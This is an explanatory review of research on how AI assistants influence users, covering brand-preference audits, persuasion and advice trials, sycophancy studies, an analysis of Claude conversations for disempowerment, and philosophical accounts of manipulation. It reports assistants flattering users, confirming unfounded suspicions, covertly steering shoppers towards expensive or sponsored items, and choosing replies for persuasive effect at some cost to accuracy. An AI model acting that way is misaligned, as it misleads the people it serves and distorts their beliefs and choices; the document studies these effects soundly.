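An assistant can favour certain products without being told to. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put 2,070 questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025. The questions covered ten topics, including laptops, hotels and universities, and were written from the points of view of different kinds of customers, such as those who want to save money and those who want the newest technology.

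For each topic, the researchers identified the brand or place that each model recommended most often and measured how often it was among the model's first five recommendations. On average, it was there in 75.9% of answers for GPT-4o, 71.2% for Gemini and 70.3% for DeepSeek. Samsung appeared in at least 91% of each model's answers about smartphones, and Tesla in about 90% of those about electric cars. When the researchers repeated the questions, the models ranked the brands in nearly the same order.

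A high figure isn't necessarily evidence of bias. Samsung makes phones at many prices, so it could reasonably be one of five suggestions for almost any buyer. The geographical pattern is harder to explain without bias. GPT-4o and Gemini recommended American options significantly more often than European ones in all eight topics that the researchers compared by region. For universities, both models' top ten were mostly American, while a well-known world ranking had five European universities and four American ones in its top ten. The comparison for weekend trips is less convincing because it relies on the cities with the most international visitors, and people often take weekend trips close to home.

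These models are no longer current, and newer ones may favour different options. The audit also measured only what the models recommended, so it can't show whether anyone bought anything as a result.

An experiment that Zac and Gal describe in the online publication *ProMarket* gives some idea of the effect on shoppers. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. People who used ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than people who used standard search. Those who used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards expensive products spent the most, over €1 more on average than the search group. No group bought clothes with better customer ratings, although such ratings are a crude measure of quality.

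Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the assistants favouring well-known brands, whereas Amazon's search favoured best sellers. They report that shoppers didn't detect the manipulation. But people who used an assistant said they trusted it less than people who used search trusted their results, so the manipulation doesn't seem to have worked by winning their trust.

### Does it help to know the individual?

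In Banchio and colleagues' theoretical model, an operator can gain a great deal by knowing a user's tastes, but the largest experiment on personalised persuasion found only a tiny benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100.

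Some models received the participant's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and others also used data on her age, gender and politics. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. By comparison, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

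Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the assistant drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points for two open-source models, but only about 0.6 for models that commercial developers had already trained extensively. So choosing replies by their predicted effect does make an assistant more persuasive to real people, at least modestly. Most of that gain came from information about how people respond in general. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

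Even without a profile, an assistant can learn about the user from what she says as they talk, so the 0.43 points are what a profile adds to that. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues asked language models to read a conversation and predict how far the participant's belief had moved, adding her demographics and personality scores didn't consistently improve the predictions. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.46 without this information and 0.45 with it.

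Experiments with expert persuaders also suggest that an AI can be very persuasive without much insight into the individual. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations with members of the public, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

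Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still fell 4.1 points short of the AI. Their disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. Normally it produced 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information it can provide quickly, and it might be smaller in spoken conversation. The researchers also report that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

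Other studies have found clearer gains from tailoring. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, in which AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study of online debates, in which models given a little demographic information were markedly more persuasive than humans, though that comparison doesn't by itself show how much the information contributed. They also cite work by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, in which targeted messages had mixed results compared with generic messages that were already persuasive.

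Part of the disagreement may come from the format. The messages in the Matz study were short advertisements, which can't respond to what the reader says, so a profile has more to add. The subject may matter too. A good statistic about hospital waiting times could persuade almost anyone, but a description of talking cats will mainly attract people who like fantasy. In the book experiment, people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant tailored its case for those books more heavily. Yang and colleagues also found that explanations matched to each person's criteria raised agreement in two of their three tasks. The results for political arguments therefore don't show that personal data are of little use for selling things.

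### From a changed choice to a changed preference

To find out whether people actually wanted the books the assistant had steered them to, Salvi and colleagues let each participant swap her book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers take this as a sign that the assistant had created genuine conviction.

Another possible explanation is that participants didn't care much about any of the books. In every group, most people preferred a dollar to a book, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. If someone has no strong preference among several novels, an assistant can easily change which one she picks, and her tastes may stay the same. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion,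 compared with 1.2 points in the search group. That small drop counts against the idea that people gave in and took books they disliked.

The best evidence of a lasting change comes from politics. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after their 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. Support for a policy is closer to a preference than the choice of a novel is, but it also depends on beliefs about what the policy would do. Facts and evidence were the most persuasive, so people may have changed their beliefs about the policies while wanting the same things as before.

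All the shopping experiments used volunteers making one choice with little at stake. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which real shoppers can usually do. Someone choosing a mortgage would probably check the assistant's advice. But people may also trust an assistant more after using it every day for a year, and some of those users will be more vulnerable than anyone in these studies. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose health might put them at risk, and Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics. These precautions were sensible, but they leave out the kind of user that the simulated assistants of Williams and colleagues learned to target. The shopping experiments also didn't follow people long enough to see whether a reader whom the assistant persuaded to choose *Norwegian Wood* later bought more realistic novels or returned to fantasy.

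## What does ordinary advice from assistants do to people?

The assistants in the shopping and persuasion experiments were instructed to promote particular products or views. Most people who ask an assistant about a sore knee or a difficult sister are using one instructed only to help. It can still influence them, if only because they may take its advice. It may also tell them what they want to hear, since training on people's approval can reward agreement. Researchers have studied these effects in randomised trials and in records of real conversations.

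### How many people follow the advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants first chose a topic from health, careers and relationships. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then randomly assigned most participants to discuss a problem in that area and the rest to chat about their hobbies.

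Of the people who discussed a problem with the assistant, 75.6% said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. People followed health advice more often than career advice, by about eight percentage points. They were least likely to follow advice about very severe problems, but 62% still said they had. They didn't seem any more careful when the advice was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

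But 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the assistant's advice. Even chats about hobbies contain suggestions, about two for every five exchanges in this trial, and some, such as trying a new compost, are easy to follow. Many people may also say yes when a researcher asks whether they took some advice. Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may have misremembered or given the answer that sounded best.

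Some people may also have already planned to do what the assistant recommended, so following its advice doesn't prove that it influenced them. The trial had no group of people with similar problems who received no advice, so it can't show how often this happened.

There is some evidence that the assistant changed what people did. When the researchers gave it personal information about the participant, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers chose at random when to provide this information, so it probably caused the small increase. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This is only a correlation, but people are less likely to have already been planning to do something if the advice to do it surprised them.

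The advice didn't make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about it. By the follow-up, the two groups felt about the same. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so it may only show that people who are ready to make changes tend to do better. Everyone in the trial had a conversation, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

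A few people could be harmed without much change in the average, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted how many participants developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold. The share was about 6–8% in every group. The researchers had filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them, although only 0.09% of the assistant's messages were potentially harmful. These results are fairly reassuring about a single conversation with a typical user, but they provide little evidence about someone in crisis who talks to an assistant every night.

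### A decision with money at stake

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked each to decide how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

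The average donation was £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Maier and colleagues count their results as only weak evidence that AI advice has no effect on donations, because the data were just 2.4 times as likely if the advice made no difference as if it made one. The test they report implies that AI advice could have lowered the average donation by about £10 or raised it by about £1, compared with no advice. People in the two advice groups also named a provisional amount before talking to anyone, and they may have stuck to it because they had named it.

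The AI advisers wrote 525 words on average, and the human advisers wrote 65. Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing. More of the AI advisers affirmed the person's plan, either openly or by building their advice on it (87%, compared with 47% of human advisers). Hardly any advisers of either kind challenged the plan.

The amounts the AI suggested averaged £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. But when the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model adapted to the user's point of view in conversation. An auditor who tested this model only with direct questions would have expected it to push people towards giving everything away.

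### Why people can follow advice without changing course

Three quarters of people in one trial said they had followed an assistant's advice, and in the other the advice made no detectable difference to what people did. These results are compatible because people can follow advice to do what they already planned. Someone who plans to give £30, hears that £30 is a generous and sensible amount, and then gives £30 has followed the advice, but she would have given the same amount without it. The more an assistant agrees with people, the more often they will follow its advice, and the weaker their doing so will be as evidence of its influence.

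The decisions were also different. People asked to split money with a charity have usually made similar choices before and can name an amount at once. Someone who asks how to sleep better may not have thought of keeping her phone out of the bedroom, so a suggestion can give her a new option, which she can try without giving up anything she wanted.

Changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the average. A few participants did change their minds drastically, and five of those who received advice changed their amount by more than £50, some after talking to the AI and some after talking to a person. But the amount people named before the conversation very strongly predicted their final donation, so most people can't have changed their amount much.

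An AI can still increase donations when that is its goal. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues described earlier, an AI raised money for Save the Children far more effectively than professional canvassers did. The assistant in the lottery experiment had no such goal and mostly helped people do what they had already planned.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Agreeing with someone's plan may do little harm if the plan is to give £30 to charity, but it could do more if the plan is to stop speaking to a friend. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026. That month, HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) quoted Cheng as saying that AI advice does not, by default, tell people they are wrong.

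The researchers first tested 11 models. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every one. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. On more general requests for advice, the models endorsed the person's actions 47% more than human respondents did.

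Maier and colleagues object that most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people like to argue. In their own experiment, the human advisers were ordinary participants with much the same instructions as the AI, and the AI still agreed with people far more often. So the finding holds, though the size of the gap depends on which humans the AI is compared with.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic version and half to one that wasn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in a separate experiment, in which 804 people read a description of an imaginary conflict and a single reply from an AI.

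One possible reason is that the sycophantic version was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. Participants nevertheless rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Those ratings may be reasonable, since experts in *When AI Gives Advice* ranked language models' answers above the most popular Reddit answers on effectiveness as well as warmth.

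Flattery may explain only part of the effect on conflicts. In the imaginary conflicts, the comparison group read a reply that sided with the Reddit voters, who thought the person was wrong. That criticism may have made people more willing to apologise, which could account for some of the difference between the groups.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), also including Cheng and Lee, compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that offered several perspectives and took no side. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures aren't identical to the earlier ones, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they leave it uncertain whether flattery makes people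 less fair to each other than an impartial answer would. Neither study measured whether participants later apologised.

### Three weeks of sympathy

Ibrahim and colleagues mainly wanted to know how repeated flattery affects people's relationships. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the US to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. For three weeks, those with an assistant talked to it every other day about topics such as their relationships and habits.

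People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but they spent no less time with others.

The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing the humans in their lives with the assistant. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by those humans than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13. A friend who asks awkward questions may seem less understanding after an evening with an assistant that asked none. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers inferred it from statistical relationships between people's answers and didn't test it directly.

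The effects were small, and some expected effects didn't appear. Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one didn't make people less humble about their opinions or more certain of them.

Another 500 participants had short conversations with all three kinds of assistant, without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Many people prefer sympathy even though they can apparently tell the assistants apart. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

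### Familiarity and personal information

An assistant can also become a regular adviser without flattering anyone. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, another received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

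Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and more useful. This happened at about the same rate in all three groups, so it didn't depend on how much the chatbot knew about them. They also became more willing to take its advice. At first they were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions, which the researchers think may be because people found it presumptuous for a stranger to know so much. But on the first day the version with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so the difference may have come from the wording of its instructions.

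Luettgau and colleagues found that giving an assistant personal information about users made them slightly more likely to follow its advice, while in this trial it initially made them less receptive. Both effects are modest, and personalisation also has only a small benefit in political persuasion. These results suggest that a profile adds less to an assistant's influence than people tend to assume, and five daily conversations seem to matter more.

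That conclusion is also weak because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, with no comparison group to show how people's answers would have changed over five days without one. People may get used to questions they answer every day, and about one in ten participants dropped out, possibly because they disliked the chatbot.

By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking humans fell in two of the groups but held steady in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that works from a file of personal data seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend.

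### A million and a half conversations

Trials exclude many of the people and situations that cause most concern. To see what happens outside trials, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to read and rate the conversations and summarise common patterns.

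The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the wildlife she cares about, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

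Asking for help isn't disempowering in itself. A patient may defer to a good doctor and still do exactly what she wants. But the doctor controls both her treatment and much of what she knows about it, so deferring could disempower her. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, and looked separately for signs that it had happened.

| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
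|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms unfounded beliefs or misinforms the user | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | None found |
| Action | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to the assistant | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. Reality distortion, the most common kind, appeared at that level in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a cautious figure for a popular assistant, that rate would still mean 76,000 conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

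In the worst cases of reality distortion, people described being followed or watched, and the assistant told them each new coincidence was proof. It mostly agreed with what users already suspected and seldom invented facts, and users returned with bigger suspicions. Some people then acted on these beliefs, for instance by ending relationships, and most of those who did expressed no regret.

Action distortion mostly involved people asking what to say to a partner or a date and sending the message the assistant wrote. In about 50 conversations, users had sent such messages to partners, exes or relatives, and many regretted it immediately. One summary includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

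These rates are rough. The model that rated the conversations came within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time. But the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level could count a conversation as severe when a person would call it moderate. The researchers say their results give a broad picture, not a precise one, and they expect rates to differ between assistants.

### What users approved of

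In a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which people had acted against their own values received a thumbs-up much less often than average, as one would expect if people had come back to complain.

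This agrees with the trials, in which people liked sycophantic answers. But it doesn't show that people liked a conversation because of the distortion. Few users rate anything, and those who do may be unusual. Someone who asks for a message to her ex may approve just because she got one. Nobody knows how she would have rated being asked what she wanted to say.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind that developers use to train assistants. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. A developer who trained directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might get a worse result.

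The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this is because the models changed, users grew more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people started giving ratings.

### Why one transcript can hardly show a changed value

Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted value judgement in the 1.5 million conversations, but they found many in which it could have occurred. People asked whether they had been wrong, or whether a boyfriend's behaviour was acceptable. The assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and users rarely objected.

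Suppose a woman describes an argument with her boyfriend, the assistant says he is manipulative, and she decides to leave him. She may have a false belief about what he did. She may have applied standards she already held after the assistant helped her see the facts. Or she may have replaced her own idea of a good partner with the assistant's. The transcript could be the same in each case. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what she thought about relationships beforehand and what she would have decided alone.

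The method depends on signs such as regret, but regret is a poor sign that an assistant has changed someone's values. Someone who sends a message and then says it wasn't her is judging it by values she still has. If the assistant had changed those values, she would probably be content with the message. Alice, whose assistant soothed her into giving up her diet, would have given the assistant a thumbs-up. Someone who did come to regret a judgement might do so a year later, and would have no reason to tell the assistant. Each transcript also covers one conversation, while values usually change over many.

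So finding no cases is very weak evidence that there were none. But Sharma and colleagues' method must have flagged some in the rated sample, because they report below-average approval for conversations there that showed signs of distorted value judgement. In those cases, the user presumably noticed and objected.

There is a little evidence that people don't automatically accept an assistant's moral views. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. But an assistant that writes fluently can usually give better reasons.

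### Choices, beliefs and reliance

Nearly all of this evidence is about choices, beliefs or actions rather than preferences. The advice trial and the donation experiment measured choices, and the advice trial relied on people's own reports of what they chose. The confirmed cases in the Claude conversations involved false beliefs, or actions that people regretted by their own unchanged standards. The lower willingness to apologise could also come from a belief, because someone who thinks she did nothing wrong has less reason to say sorry, however much she values the friendship.

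The two longer trials measured reliance, which comes closer to measuring preferences. Choosing to take a problem to an assistant rather than a friend reflects a real preference, and three weeks of sympathetic responses from an assistant shifted it slightly. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that the shift was mostly associated with feeling understood. People may have wanted to be understood all along and changed only their beliefs about whether an assistant could help with that.

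The DeepMind trial comes closest to showing a change in values. After five days, participants in all three groups were more inclined to say that it is acceptable for people to seek care or friendship from a chatbot, or to tell it intimate things. These are opinions about how people should live, but many people have only recently begun to form opinions about chatbots, and the researchers didn't ask again after the participants had gone a month without a chatbot.

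## What counts as respecting a person's decision process?

An experiment can show that an assistant changed someone's mind, but not whether it did so in an acceptable way. That takes a standard for how an adviser may affect a person's decision process, meaning the steps by which she forms beliefs, weighs what matters to her and settles on a choice. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several. Nearly all of them object to lies and threats, so the differences between them show up better in cases with no threats or outright lies:

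- **The walking assistant.** A man with high blood pressure asks an assistant whether he should walk every day. It has twenty true facts to choose from, and it mentions the three that it predicts are most likely to get him walking.
- **The flattering assistant.** A woman describes a quarrel with her sister, and an assistant praises her patience. It learned to do this because users gave such replies high ratings.
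- **The coach.** A man hires a coach to stop him drinking on weeknights. The coach sends reminders, praises him when he manages it and makes him feel a little guilty when he doesn't.
- **The jazz feed.** A video feed shows a woman slightly more jazz each week because she watches it to the end. Jazz used to bore her, and after a year she loves it.

### Influence that people can't see

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. It can cost her money, but they think the deeper harm is to her autonomy, her ability to run her own life. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, quotes their explanation that influence is covert when the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

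The coach isn't manipulative by this definition, because his client knows what he is doing and why. The jazz feed is covert, because the woman would struggle to discover that the share of jazz had gradually risen all year, but finishing a video because she enjoys it is hardly a weakness. The flattering assistant does exploit a weakness, the liking for praise, and the woman can see the praise but not the training that produced it.

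The walking assistant's influence is also partly hidden, because the man can read all three facts but doesn't know how the assistant chose them. The assistant probably exploits a weakness if it tells him about a neighbour's stroke because vivid stories move him more than statistics do, but it doesn't if it picks the facts that bear most closely on his own health.

Defenders of this definition accept that people can manipulate someone with true and helpful information. Suppose a woman wants to drink less and worries about her weight. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she drinks less. On this view her friends manipulated her, even though she already wanted to drink less, because she didn't know that anyone was trying to influence her.

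It is hard to say exactly what has to be visible. Cass Sunstein, who helped introduce nudges, asks whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Defenders answer that smokers already have a roughly correct idea of why the pictures are there, and that an influence is hidden when it violates such ordinary assumptions. This is a good answer for cigarettes, but people's assumptions about AI advisers are less settled. Still, the man probably assumes that he is getting the three most important facts, and if so, the walking assistant violates that assumption.

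Klenk's main objection is that people can manipulate someone openly. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York, so he spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. She sees exactly what he is doing, but feels guilty anyway and cancels the trip. In another example, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches thirty. She had no plans to have children and knows exactly how the targeting works, yet she begins to have doubts.

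Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, deny that such cases are manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Coercion seems the wrong description of the baby adverts, because they haven't removed any of the woman's options, even though she never agreed to let them change her mind.

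Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a customer notices that a car salesman is appealing to his pride, the influence isn't hidden, so by this definition the salesman hasn't manipulated him. Klenk worries that this puts the burden on victims to be alert, and that governments would respond by educating the public while leaving manipulators alone. This objection is weaker, because a locked door can stop a burglar from stealing anything without making it entirely the householder's job to prevent burglary.

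The examples of open manipulation show that manipulation doesn't require secrecy. Secrecy may still be a useful warning sign. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

### Bypassing reason, or failing to engage it

According to Carroll and colleagues, Robert Noggle's survey of the philosophical literature describes three common accounts of manipulation: influence that bypasses reason, trickery and pressure.

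The pressure account fits the guilt-tripping father well, but it also fits the coach, whose client pays him to apply pressure. Noggle has developed his own version of the trickery account. On this account, beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things a person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation, and to manipulate someone is to push one of these away from that ideal. The flattering assistant does this if it leaves the woman prouder of her behaviour than she should be. The jazz feed doesn't, because there is nothing wrong with loving jazz. The walking assistant doesn't either, unless the story about the stroke frightens the man far more than his risk warrants.

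The idea of bypassing reason is too broad. The woman never reasoned her way to liking jazz, but hardly anyone reasons their way to a taste in music. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic films about texting while driving. These may tell viewers nothing new and work mainly by horrifying them, yet they aren't clearly manipulative.

Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Applying this test doesn't require establishing what the adviser intended or whether it hid anything. The flattering assistant does badly because it gives the woman a reason to stop thinking about the quarrel. The walking assistant does fairly well because it gives the man facts to think about, though only facts that support walking.

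The result for the coach depends on which of the man's decisions one examines. A pang of guilt doesn't prompt much reflection, but he may have reflected for months before hiring the coach to make him feel guilty. The jazz feed never prompted the woman to reflect.

Klenk thinks Sunstein's test is mistaken, because people often have good reasons for things they do without deliberating. He also points out that the word "sufficiently" relies on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate. He proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it will reveal to her any reasons she has for doing so. He is still manipulating her if he cares a great deal whether she has such reasons but not whether his method shows them to her.

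This account gives a clearer answer about the walking assistant, because a fact can be true and still be a weak reason. Suppose walking would lower the man's blood pressure, and his brother-in-law has recently taken it up. If the assistant selects facts purely by their predicted effect, it will mention the brother-in-law whenever that works better. Its influence is then careless in Klenk's sense, even on days when the most persuasive fact is also the best reason. An assistant would not be careless if it first narrowed the list to facts relevant to the man's health and then chose the ones he would find easiest to understand.

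Klenk doesn't think careless influence is always wrong. Parents of small children often use whatever works, and he suspects this is usually permissible. So his account identifies manipulation, but it takes a separate moral argument to settle which manipulation is objectionable.

### Manipulation by a system with uncertain intentions

Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intention, and Klenk's requires an aim, but it is unclear whether a trained program has either. Carroll and colleagues deal with this by breaking manipulation into four features that researchers can examine separately: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

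A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward. This incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. The system may never learn to act on it, and a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating the novels and websites it was trained on, even if nobody rewards those habits.

Carroll and colleagues define intent without making claims about the system's mind. In their definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and doesn't excuse its designers.

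One test for such planning, based on work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose the man stops responding to statistics. If the walking assistant switches to stories, and to something else when the stories stop working, it is evidently choosing its words for their effect. If it keeps reciting statistics, it may be acting only out of habit. One could test the flattering assistant the same way with users who dislike praise. If it dropped the compliments and found subtler ways to agree with these users, it would seem to be planning.

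Tests like this are still at an early stage. Some other definitions of intent require researchers to know what the system predicts will happen and how much it values each outcome, which they can't directly observe in a language model. Carroll and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires. But they also see a problem with leaving intent out, because a system that tried something harmful and covert once, at random, would then count as manipulating people.

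Another approach is to look at the developers. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone without being aware of intending to, if he has an aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. This describes a company that trains an assistant to win approval and doesn't check how the assistant does so. One could then hold the company responsible for manipulating the woman without deciding whether the program intended anything. The argument doesn't cover a company that checked carefully and missed the problem, though the woman would be just as badly misled.

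Harm is the hardest feature to define. On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. A form that registers people as organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, because changing a default takes effort. The form seems harmless by that definition, yet some people think it harms those it registers by bypassing their judgement. To avoid such arguments, some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues reply that a program would then count as manipulative for selecting maths exercises for a student who asked for help with maths.

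Here is how the four features apply to the four cases.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking assistant | Yes, if it scores by getting people to walk | Yes, in the planning sense | Partial: he can't see how it chose the facts | No |
| Flattering assistant | Yes | Unclear | Partial: she can't see why it praises her | Probably, if it prolongs the quarrel |
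| Coach | Yes, his fee | Yes | No | No |
| Jazz feed | Only if jazz lovers watch more | Unclear | Mostly | Depends what she would have done otherwise |

The walking assistant shows clearer signs of intent than the flattering one and is at least as covert, but it benefits the man. Anyone who calls the flattery manipulative and the health advice acceptable must therefore rely heavily on harm, the feature people agree about least.

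### Taking part in one's own change

Most of these tests suit single decisions better than a year of gradual change. When someone's values change, it is also unclear whether to judge the result by her old values or her new ones, and the two judgments may differ. One proposal in research on AI and changing values is therefore to judge the process instead. Under this proposal, a change is legitimate to the degree that the person helps determine it and can slow, stop or redirect it along the way.

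Suppose three people come to love jazz. The first dozed through a concert but suspected he was missing something, so he spent weeks listening attentively until he could hear it. The second joined a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. The third watched what her feed showed her. All three have the same taste, and most people would object only to what the cult did. The feed falls between the attentive listening and the cult. The woman could have closed the app on any evening, but she never set out to like jazz, a company's commercial interests shaped what she saw, and compulsive viewing may have made it harder for her to stop.

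The coach does very well on this account, since his client chose the change and can dismiss him. The flattering assistant does badly if months of praise lower the woman's standards for how to treat her sister, because she doesn't know there is anything to correct. The walking assistant may not change the man's values at all.

On this account, an adviser can also fail to respect a person's decision process by preventing his preferences from changing, so leaving them as they are is not a neutral policy. For example, an assistant that only suggested hobbies to fit a person's known tastes would make it harder for him to discover new tastes.

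Critics have pointed out that people often take on the values of those around them. Someone who joins a new workplace may at first only pretend to care about its ideals, but after a few years come to care about them sincerely. She took little active part in the change, yet few people would call it illegitimate.

If taking part in a change to one's preferences means deliberately working towards it, as the attentive listener did, then most of what people learn from their families and friends is illegitimate. If it means only being free to leave, then the jazz feed is legitimate, and so are many worse things. A defender can reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a system that responds to each attempt to leave with something more tempting allows less freedom than a workplace does. That seems right, but it leaves open how much freedom is enough.

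Taking part in the process isn't enough either. In another critic's example, someone earns a million dollars each time he takes a pill that makes him 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes him less reluctant to take another. He chooses to take every pill, yet the result is terrible. He had the ability to turn back when he took the first one, even if he gradually lost it afterwards.

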